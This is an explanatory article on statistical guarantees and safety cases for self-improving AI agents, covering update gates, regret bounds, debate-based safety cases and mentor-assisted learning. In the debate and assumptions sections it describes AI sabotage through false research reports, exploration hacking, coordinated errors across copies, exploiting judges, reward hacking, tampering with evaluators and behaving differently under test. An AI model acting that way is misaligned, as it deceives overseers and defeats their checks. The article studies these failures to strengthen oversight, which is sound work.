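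The proof is short. Call a test a failure if it accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The probability that test k fails is at most αₖ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(any test fails) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The union bound does not require the tests to be independent, so it applies even though the result of one test affects which candidates the developer proposes next. Each test must still be valid given everything that happened before it, so the developer has to finalize the candidate before drawing the data used to test it.

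With probability at least 1 − δ, no test gives a wrong result and every accepted change is an improvement, so expected performance never falls as long as the score and the population of cases stay the same. The tests allow no margin for loss, so small losses cannot build up over many changes.

For a series with no fixed end, Wu and colleagues suggest the schedule

αₖ = δ / [k(k+1)].

Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the twentieth 0.00012. An e-value must therefore reach 40 in the first test and 8,400 in the twentieth. A test uses up its share even if it rejects its candidate, and restarting the software does not restore that share. If the shop knows it will run exactly twenty tests, it can instead give each one 0.0025.

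To measure actual errors, Wu and colleagues needed a task in which they knew the true effect of every change. They used a program that estimates integrals by dividing the range into intervals. A change altered the number of intervals, and the score was the share of 36 integrals that the program solved within a set tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. Every candidate first went through a screening on eight randomly drawn integrals. One policy accepted any candidate that scored higher in the screening, while two others also required a test based on e-values. The results at a tolerance of 0.001 were as follows:

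| Policy | Runs that accepted a non-improving change | Final share of integrals solved | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Test at 5% for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Testing clearly prevented bad updates, but the shared error budget brought no further benefit. Testing each candidate at a fixed 5% level did just as well with fewer comparisons. Screening alone recovered from most of its mistakes and finished only about two points lower. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score as both policies that used testing.

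A second set of simulations used artificial candidates with known effects. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted a non-improving change in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% at the fixed 5% level. Almost all of the difference came from changes with exactly zero effect, which do no damage. These rates are far below 64% because that figure assumes every harmful candidate has the full 5% chance of passing, while a clearly worse candidate has a much smaller chance.

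When Wu and colleagues applied the method to their image classifier, the first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws that its predecessor got wrong, and wrong on 954 that its predecessor got right, so the gate accepted it. Training then continued from the new model. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development data, but in the test it corrected only 401 of its predecessor's errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. Two tests are too few to estimate an error rate, but the second shows that a small gain on development data can disappear on a new sample.

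### PACE

PACE controls the error probability of each decision separately and does not limit it across the whole series. It would normally accept at most one in twenty of the candidates that bring no improvement, however many the agent proposes. ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models that revised their own instructions, mainly for solving school mathematics problems, and compared it with the common rule of accepting any candidate that scores higher on a small test set.

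In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the model could remove for a large gain. PACE accepted only that change. The common rule accepted about three changes per run, and in a separate check on 120 problems, 30% to 42% of those changes brought no improvement. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stops early. In another experiment, no large gain was available and the models answered with some randomness. The common rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy hardly changed.

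ZayxShawn also tried a correction for repeated testing across the series and found it too cautious, because at its strictest setting it missed the planted improvement. The experiments used only three to five runs per setting, too few to show that a correction is unnecessary in general. Limiting the error probability of each decision is not enough for a safety case that covers a year of updates. The shop would also have to limit the number of tests and add up their error probabilities.

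### TRUST

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues designed, counts an update as unacceptable if it lowers performance by at least a margin ε. The false evolution rate is the share of accepted updates in a series that are unacceptable, averaged over many possible series. TRUST guarantees that this rate is at most a chosen limit q. If the rate were exactly at a limit of 10%, one unacceptable update among ten accepted ones would be about average.

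TRUST starts with an error budget of q. When it tests a candidate update at level α after R earlier acceptances, it deducts α/(R + 1) from the budget. A bad update has at most an α chance of being accepted, and would then make up at most 1/(R + 1) of all accepted updates, so the deduction covers its expected contribution to the share of bad updates. The deductions total at most q, so the expected share of bad updates is also at most q.

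Each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass. Dividing q = 0.30 equally over 30 rounds allows a deduction of 0.01 per round. The first test then has a level of 0.01, and a test after four acceptances has a level of 0.05, so the required e-value falls from 100 to 20. A language model can instead give promising candidates a larger share of the budget. Its judgement does not affect the guarantee, because TRUST sets the level before it uses the test results.

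Gao and colleagues compared the gates on HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from several documents, DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash revised their own instructions, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, with five runs for each combination of model and benchmark. The table gives averages over the six combinations:

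| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST had the highest average gain, but it beat the gate that accepts any higher score by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with five runs per combination. That simpler gate did better on two of the six combinations. TRUST's stronger result was in avoiding setbacks, as the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and almost 5 points under the simpler gate.

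The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% is much larger than the theorem guarantees. In these experiments q was 30% and the margin was ten points, so the theorem guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. The measured figures use a stricter definition, which counts every update that brought no improvement. The reported standard errors imply that the 2.78% comes from two of TRUST's thirty runs. In one run, half of the accepted updates brought no improvement, and in the other a third did.

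### Drift under TRUST

TRUST compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, so losses within its margin can still accumulate. With a margin of ten points, nine accepted updates that each lose 9.9 points would take an agent from 90% to below 1%. None of these updates would count as unacceptable, so the false evolution rate would be zero. With the shop's margin of one point, twenty updates that each lose 0.9 points would take the refund agent to 72%.

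Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the final gain, which takes these losses into account:

final gain ≥ (1 − e^(−κn)) × (improvements proposed) − (tolerated losses) − (larger losses).

The first term covers the improvements the proposer is expected to find. The gate misses a smaller share of these improvements as n, the number of examples in each test, grows. The tolerated losses can be as large as ε for each accepted update. The last term multiplies any loss beyond the margin by the level of the test that might let it through.

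Suppose the proposer finds improvements worth 12 points over a year, and the gate accepts ten updates that each lose half a point. With large samples and no larger losses, the bound gives a net gain of about 7 points. If the proposer finds no improvements and the gate accepts twenty harmful updates, each within the one-point margin, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 points. The theorem shows how drift reduces the final gain but does not separately limit drift.

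The shop could not calculate a figure for its safety case from this bound, because the constant κ has no stated value and the result holds only for sufficiently large samples. The result also assumes that the proposer almost certainly finds at least one improvement and that each test uses only a small part of the available data.

The very small setbacks in the experiments suggest that drift is slow when the proposer is trying to improve the agent. To rule out drift, the shop could also test each new version against a fixed one, much as BAC tests against every version approved so far. For example, it could require every new version to be at most two points below version 7. The total decline from version 7 would then stay within two points however many updates followed, except for errors in the tests, which need a separate budget.

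### The price in missed improvements

A strict error budget requires more data or rejects more good updates. The candidate that gains two points by winning six out of ten disagreements needs about 1,500 requests for an 80% chance of passing a sign test at the 5% level. At the twentieth test's level of 0.00012, it needs about 5,000 requests for the same chance. That is only five days of traffic, so the shop could collect them. With only 1,500 requests, the candidate would pass about one time in ten.

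Wu and colleagues found a similar fall with a limit of 512 observations per test. For one small but real improvement, the chance of passing was 29% at the 5% level and under 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth test. No other test could have raised the second figure above 15% with the same observations and error probability, so the low chance of passing is mostly due to the combination of a strict level and a small sample.

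This explains why the Statistical Gödel Machine did so badly in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. Each benchmark had only 200 validation examples. One version of the method accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs. With so little data, a developer who insists on a strict lifetime guarantee may gain little from trying to update the agent.

If the levels keep shrinking while the evidence in each test stays limited, a system may eventually stop changing. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of accepted updates is finite under a condition on how strong the evidence from one test can be. Their bound does not predict when the updates will stop. For tests with 512 yes-or-no observations, it permits 2⁵¹² × δ acceptances, far more than any system could make.

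Missing an improvement often does little harm, since the developer may propose it again. TRUST accepted only 14% of the improving candidates and still finished with the highest average gain. Feng and colleagues observed the same effect with software retrained on growing data, because improvements too small to detect accumulated until a later version passed easily. Delay matters more when the current version is doing harm, for example if the shop has just found a way to reduce data disclosures. The shop could then impose a temporary limit on the agent while the test runs.

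### Reusing test data

All these budgets require each test to be valid given the history, and reusing a test set can violate that condition. Developers learn from the scores of earlier candidates, so later candidates may perform better on the stored requests than on new ones.

Scores alone can be enough to produce a false gain, even if nobody looks at the stored requests used for testing. Suppose 100 rules each grant or refuse 1,000 stored requests, tossing a coin for each request. If we reverse the decisions of every rule that scores below 50% and then let all 100 rules vote, the vote will be right on about 60% of the stored requests but on only 50% of new ones.

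Using fresh requests for every test avoids the problem, and a shop with 1,000 requests a day can usually collect them. The main burden is the staff time needed to judge the decisions. Developers who have only a fixed set of examples need another solution.

Wu and colleagues prove that a test using fresh random draws from a fixed pool remains valid even if the same examples have appeared before, as long as the claim is only about the pool. In the coin-toss example, their test would correctly confirm that the vote is right on 60% of the pool, even though the vote is useless for new requests.

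TRUST makes the test harder to pass as more of its examples come from earlier rounds. The developer chooses a number β for the largest bias that reuse could cause, and TRUST multiplies it by the probability that the next example has appeared before. With the settings used in the experiments, a candidate passes only if the test establishes that it loses less than ten points when all the examples are new, or less than eight when all of them are reused. Without the correction, 23% of accepted updates on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash brought no improvement. This fell to 10% with β = 0.01 and to zero with β = 0.03.

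The guarantee holds only if β is at least as large as the actual bias. Gao and colleagues say they do not address how to find the right β from data. The shop could get a rough idea of the bias by comparing gains on its stored requests with gains on fresh ones, but a safety case would have to state β as an assumption.

PACE does not correct for reusing the same problems. ZayxShawn used the same 40 problems throughout a run and treats the effect of this as an empirical question. PACE's theorem assumes that a candidate's results are a fair stream of new evidence, and this assumption becomes harder to defend with every round of feedback from those problems.

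### Limits on model capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study what happens when an agent can change the kind of model it uses. They measure the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for rules that grant a refund when a number exceeds a threshold, and d + 1 for rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d.

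Suppose an agent raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves the fit to its training data. With 20 different examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, including random ones. Once the agent reaches that degree, its perfect fit provides no evidence about the next request, even though each increase looked like an improvement.

Wang and colleagues consider all the models that an agent could reach through its own rule for modifying itself. They prove that learning guarantees covering every possible distribution of cases remain valid if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. Keeping each version simple is not enough, because even if each version is a family containing a single fixed rule, which has a VC dimension of zero, an agent that may replace its rule with any other can eventually reach a collection whose VC dimension is infinite.

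The proof applies a classical theorem of learning theory to the reachable collection. The result covers the worst case, and large neural networks often perform better on new data than such theory predicts. Any model that fits on a computer of fixed size has finite capacity, so in practice the size of that capacity relative to the amount of data matters.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates for accepting changes to a model. The developer first fixes a set of permitted models and calculates a number e such that, with high probability, every permitted model's validation error is within e of its true error. The first gate rejects any candidate outside the set. The second accepts a candidate only if its validation error is lower than the current model's by at least 2e + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Each of the two validation errors may be off by e, so every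 accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. An agent with a 10% error rate and a τ of one percentage point can therefore accept at most ten changes. The developer can reuse the validation data as often as needed because e is calculated to cover every permitted model.

The required gain can be impossible to reach even for a modest collection. Suppose the shop's engineers may change only one instruction of 20 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10⁸⁰ instructions. With 5,000 stored requests and an error probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give an e of about 13.7 points. A candidate would then have to score more than 27 points above the incumbent. An agent that is already right on 90% of requests can gain at most ten points. Reducing the required gain to two points plus τ would take about 940,000 requests, or more than two and a half years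 of traffic.

The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to alter the gates. The acceptance test needs no capacity limit when it uses fresh data, because a paired test on a frozen candidate is valid however complex the candidate is. Even at the strict level of the twentieth test, about 5,000 fresh requests give a good chance of detecting the two-point gain.

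## Guarantees for systems that learn while deployed

A paired test requires a frozen candidate. If the refund agent learns from every correction staff make, it may change many times a day, so the shop never has a finished version to test. For systems like this, researchers try to limit the system's total losses while it learns.

They measure the loss as regret. Let uₜ(π) be the value of the decision that policy π makes on request t. After T requests, the agent's regret is

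R = Σ [ uₜ(reference policy) − uₜ(agent) ].

The reference is usually the best fixed policy in some class, and nobody knows which one that is until the period ends.

Total regret can keep growing while the average regret per request shrinks. Suppose the agent makes √T more wrong decisions than the reference in its first T requests. After 10,000 requests, it has made 100 extra mistakes, or 1% of its decisions. After a million, it has made 1,000 extra mistakes, or 0.1%. Researchers call regret sublinear if the average tends to zero.

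Online gradient descent, a simple learning method, can achieve sublinear regret. After each decision, it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that decision. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a standard theorem that limits its average regret to

3DG / (2√T),

where D is the largest distance between two permitted settings of the parameters and G is the steepest slope of the loss. The theorem requires a convex loss, which has no valleys apart from the lowest one. With such a loss, the slope at the current setting limits how much better any other setting could have done. If the reference did much better, the next step tends to bring the learner closer to it, and this can't go on for long because the distance is at most D. The theorem holds even if an opponent picks each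 loss after seeing the learner's current setting, so it doesn't need a stable population of requests.

The limit on regret depends heavily on the constants D and G. When both equal 1, the average regret over the shop's 365,000 requests a year is at most 0.0025. A model with a million parameters, each between 0 and 1, has a D of 1,000, which raises the limit to about 2.5. That limit is uninformative if losses lie between 0 and 1, because average regret then cannot exceed 1 anyway.

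### Low-stakes settings

In *Low-Stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano asks when a regret bound would be enough for safety. He calls a setting low-stakes if nobody would care much about any small number of decisions. The developer can then train the system on the cases that come up, without having to foresee the difficult ones. Suppose the refund agent needs 5,000 requests to adapt to a postal strike that lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. It makes about 250 extra mistakes, which cost the shop at most 50,000 euros.

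Christiano's bound depends on three quantities. T is the total number of decisions. The latency, k, is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train the system on the latest data. To define the third quantity, let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system gives output y at step t and acts exactly as intended from then on. The most that one decision can lose, ρ, is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs. The goal is to keep the total value within an amount of order

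ρk√T

of what a system that always acted as intended would achieve.

Because each Uₜ assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, the losses from separate mistakes add up to exactly the total loss. Suppose perfect behaviour on three requests would be worth 1,000 euros. A mistake on the first reduces the best attainable total to 900 euros, the second decision is right, and a mistake on the third reduces the total to 850 euros. The two drops, 100 and 50, add up to the 150 euros lost.

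For the refund agent's payments, ρ is 200 euros because of the payment block. At 365,000 requests a year, the most that the agent could lose is 73 million euros. The expression then depends on how often the engineers retrain:

| Decisions before retraining (k) | Time between updates | ρk√T | Share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1.5 minutes | 0.12 million euros | 0.2% |
| 10 | About 15 minutes | 1.2 million euros | 1.7% |
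| 100 | About 2.5 hours | 12 million euros | 17% |
| 1,000 | One day | 121 million euros | 166% |

The expression is smaller than the stake only if k is smaller than √T, which is about 604 here. Retraining every night would therefore give the shop no useful limit in the first year. The expression would fall below the stake only after more than a million requests, which would take nearly three years.

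These figures only illustrate how the bound grows, because "of order" leaves out a constant factor. A factor of five would raise the bound from 1.2 million to 6 million euros, and a factor of about 60 would raise it to the full amount at stake. The shop would also have to add the reference policy's losses. If the best policy the agent could learn still decides 5% of requests wrongly, those mistakes can cost up to 3.65 million euros a year.

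Christiano concedes that the proof covers only convex losses, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. He argues that it is still reasonable to expect a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find. Any convincing method for producing a well-behaved model must already explain why such a model is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one. The argument is plausible, but a safety case that used it would have to present it as a judgement supported by experiments.

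A deployment can cause harm even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in a thousand tiny steps, none of which people understand. His bound rules this out only if the training rewards the right decisions. Staff can judge a random sample of refunds, but for many tasks developers want to give AI systems, nobody can quickly tell a good output from a bad one.

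### A safety case based on debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method for such tasks. Two AI systems argue for and against an answer, a judge decides which system won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not find the flaw in a long argument can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on this method. The system is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, in runs of about 12 hours that each replace one to two weeks of human work. At the end of each run, it sends out a research paper and the developer resets the data centre. A separately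 trained checker then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it comes out as true in every debate.

The sketch has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the two debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers in use below a slightly higher limit, ε.
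4. With that many errors, the agent still cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim can be only partly proved. A proof can establish that a suitable pair of debaters exists and that one doesn't need vastly more computing power than the other. Rewards that have stopped rising can provide evidence that training has converged. But the developer must also show that training ended at the right equilibrium, and Buhl and colleagues offer little support for this step. They cite a result that equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that debate between language models is not such a game.

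For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that examines every argument and counterargument and asks the judge about each endpoint. If every claim has ten subclaims and the debate goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 endpoints. A real debate follows a single path, so a proof has to show that it still leads to nearly the same answers. Such a proof would not show that the imaginary process finds the truth. For example, a debater might use "late" to mean ten days in one subclaim and forty in another, and a judge who sees only one endpoint would miss the switch. The judges must also be free of large systematic errors, which the developer would have to test on questions with known answers. Finally, small errors in the subclaims must not overturn the conclusion. This condition is called stability, and Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for it blank.

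The third claim rests on the low-stakes argument, so it inherits the unproved step from convex losses to neural networks. The developer must also show that the retraining works as designed and happens often enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average regret no longer tends to zero. Suppose the refund agent has k = 10 and training through debate leaves 1% of its answers wrong. Ignoring constants, the first term is 1.2 million euros after one year and 3.8 million after ten, while the second is 0.7 million after one year and 7.3 million after ten. Further training can't reduce the average regret below about 2 euros per request, because the errors come from the debate itself.

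For the fourth claim, experts estimate how many bad actions the agent would need for a successful sabotage, and the developer calculates how likely that many are in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 30. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But a limit on the average error rate doesn't make the errors independent. An agent that took exactly 30 bad actions in every third run, and none in the others, would also have an error rate of 1%. The developer therefore also needs to argue that errors don't cluster. Frequent retraining within a run could provide part of that argument, since a burst of bad actions would quickly lower the agent's reward. Buhl and colleagues add the resets to stop the agent from coordinating its errors across runs, although they note that copies of the same system might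 coordinate without communicating.

They conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind. The sketch is still useful to a reviewer because it shows that even a perfect theorem about debate would cover only a small part of a safety case.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries and that earns a high reward. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids some behaviour so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might leave out a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. If it uses the counterargument in one debate in a million, 10,000 training debates have only a 1% chance of including it.

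Rewards would then level off just as they do at a real equilibrium, so the developer couldn't distinguish the two situations using the main evidence of convergence. The developer could have a sound theorem about honest play at equilibrium but a model that never reached equilibrium. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not missing substantial rewards.

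Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a guarantee against exploration hacking. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. They also suggest predicting the returns from further exploration with a separate model, or looking for signs of missed rewards in the network's internal structure. They prefer this problem to detecting hidden intentions more broadly, because missed reward is clearly defined. However, finding more of the reward helps only if the reward function is correct.

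Exploration hacking was a hypothetical concern when the sketch appeared. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since found in *Exploration Hacking* that it is a possible failure of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models, and that developers can detect simple forms of it.

### Progress on debate protocols

When Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, they expected a new debate protocol to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. But the dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but would have to factor the number to find out which.

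Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. If the prover is right about the direction of an error, it earns a reward proportional to the error's size. In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover can't tell which range does, so it will usually pick one that doesn't, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to one percentage point, and the prover earns very little.

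The theorem guarantees that a prover that answers correctly can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, provided its argument is stable. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the average reward low, whether or not the argument is stable. An argument has stability number s if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × e. When 66 of 99 studies support a drug, s is about 4, because roughly a quarter of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. When 50 of 99 support it, s is 50, because one wrong study is enough. An argument like the one from 50 studies loses the debate even when it is correct, so the protocol gives up some usefulness for safety.

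Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. The conditions are demanding. With s = 4 and five levels of subclaims, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires stability to hold on all but about 2.4 questions in a million. The debaters must also be so close to equilibrium that they have less than 2.4 millionths of a point left to gain, on a reward scale from −1 to 1. The estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion.

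An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. A developer who had based a safety case on the earlier version would have cited a theorem with an invalid proof.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After the first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, her opponent Bob may either show that the claim depends too much on single subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of hitting a false one by picking at random. Over five levels his chance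 falls to about 1 in 1,000, and exposing the lie with 95% probability would take around 3,100 debates. Checking every endpoint would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average over many, and because honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it only queries human judgement as a black box. Any large further gain must therefore come from knowledge of how people judge.

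Both protocols assume that the judge's answers are correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop that assumption and treat debate as a problem of learning over many rounds. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems where wrong verdicts do more harm. If the learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, r wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × r. With d = 10 and a judge who errs in 1% of debates, the learner might be wrong about 10% of the time, up to a constant factor. They also find problems that competing debaters can never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters could after a fixed number of mistakes. A proof about the game's equilibrium doesn't reveal these failures, because it assumes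 that both sides already know how the judge decides.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helps judges when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, but short debates without full access to the information did not help. Training with a weaker language model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The title's contrast between humans and weaker AI models matters for the sketch, because Buhl and colleagues plan to use a model that imitates human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained on AI feedback exploited flawed rewards less when debate was used. It leaves to future work the tasks without automatic scoring, for which developers most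 need debate.

### When one mistake is irreparable

Continued training corrects a system only after it has made mistakes, so it can't help a customer whose address the agent has already disclosed. Sublinear regret provides little protection here. If the agent made √T more disclosures than the reference, that would be about 604 extra in the first year, even though the average excess per request tends to zero.

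The bound also becomes less informative as ρ increases. If a single decision could cost the shop 10 million euros, ρk√T with k = 10 would be about 60 billion euros. In the debate sketch, the fourth claim fails by definition once a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome. The third also fails, because a model might behave well throughout training and misbehave only on a decision that matters. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the system could generate many candidate actions and be trained on them before carrying any out. They expect this to help keep the error rate down but not to make a high-stakes setting safe on its own.

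### Learning by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that may not try dangerous actions to see what happens. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step t, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product

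μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Even a high μ at each step can lead to a very low product. With a μ of 0.9999, the refund agent's chance of a year without a disclosure is about 10⁻¹⁶.

Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the average, to tend to zero as T grows. The agent never observes μ, because in real life we see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from one case in another lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some constant L.

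This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret tends to 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. In their construction, the cases lie on a line divided into many sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. With a million requests, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but over the million requests the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

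The positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Such a class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent choosing the cases can force on the best possible learner. A finite VC dimension is enough instead if the cases are not too concentrated in any small region.

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. At other steps it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy proposes only if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The total regret tends to zero because the weights keep the number of mistakes small and the similarity check limits the danger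 of each one.

How often the agent asks depends on n, the number of features that describe a case. With constant and logarithmic factors left out, the bound on regret is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a question is T^(−1/(4n+2)). For the shop's 365,000 requests a year, this gives:

| Features (n) | Regret | Share of requests with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 28% |
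| 10 | 0.54 | 74% |

The missing factors make these figures worse. The logarithm alone is about 13, which raises the bound on the number of questions above the number of requests in every row. More experience helps slowly, since T must grow 64-fold with one feature, and about four trillion-fold with ten, to halve the share of questions. The algorithm is also impractical to run. With one feature and a VC dimension of 10, it may have to keep weights for about 10⁵³ policies. For the shop, the theorem can justify designing the agent to pass unfamiliar cases to staff, but it can't provide that agent's disclosure rate.

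### What the mentor must be like

The guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor is a member of staff who discloses data on 1 request in 100,000, they have a 2.6% chance of handling a year of the shop's requests without a disclosure. An agent that was certain to disclose something during the year would have a regret of just 0.026. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

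The mentor must follow a fixed policy and be available at every step, but doesn't have to make the best possible decisions. Real staff may find this hard, because even the most favourable row of the table implies about 118 questions a day, and people who answer that many may become less careful in the afternoon. The mentor must also recognise a dangerous case on sight, because the agent later applies the same answer to similar cases.

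The comparison covers only the cases the agent meets. If one of its replies leads a customer to ask a more dangerous question, the theorem compares the agent with a mentor who faces that same question, even though the mentor's own replies might never have prompted it. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn nearly optimal behaviour, while asking the mentor ever fewer questions, when its actions can permanently change what happens next.

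## Checking the assumptions behind the proof

Every guarantee described so far gives a limit if certain assumptions hold. A reviewer can check the mathematics on paper, but whether the assumptions hold depends on the shop, its customers and its agent.

To find the assumptions, the reviewer goes through the proof and notes each step that relies on a fact about the world. For each one, they write down what would make it false, how that would show, and what would then remain of the guarantee. Some entries take minutes. The paired test assumes that version 8 stayed frozen and that the engineers fixed the sample size in advance. A digital fingerprint of the model file and a dated test plan settle both. Four other assumptions are harder to check:

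| Assumption | What would make it false | How that would show | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases resemble cases in use | A postal strike, a new refund rule, customers who adapt to the agent | A different mix of requests, or more errors in staff reviews | A weaker limit, if the change is small |
| The score measures what matters | Staff misjudge decisions, or automatic tests reject correct answers | Independent judges disagree with the score | A true statement about the score |
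| The system cannot affect its evaluator | The agent can reach the test data, the verdicts or the test software | Access logs, or fingerprints that don't match | Often nothing |
| The system behaves under test as in use | The agent responds to signs that it is in a test | Possibly not at all before release | A statement about behaviour in tests |

### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a system was tested and those that arise in use. Banerjee and Raju point out that, because of this difference, the same system can be more dangerous under different deployment conditions, so risk is not a fixed property of a model.

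The mix of requests may change, as in the postal strike that lowered the refund agent's accuracy from 90% to 85%. If the agent's accuracy on each type of request stays the same, the shop can calculate the new overall accuracy from the new share of each type, without another test.

The right answers may change while the requests stay the same. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. In May, version 8 was right to grant a refund on day 20, but now it should refuse. Software that looks for unusual requests would not detect the change, because customers write the same messages as before. Staff reviewing recent decisions would find the errors, provided they apply the new rule.

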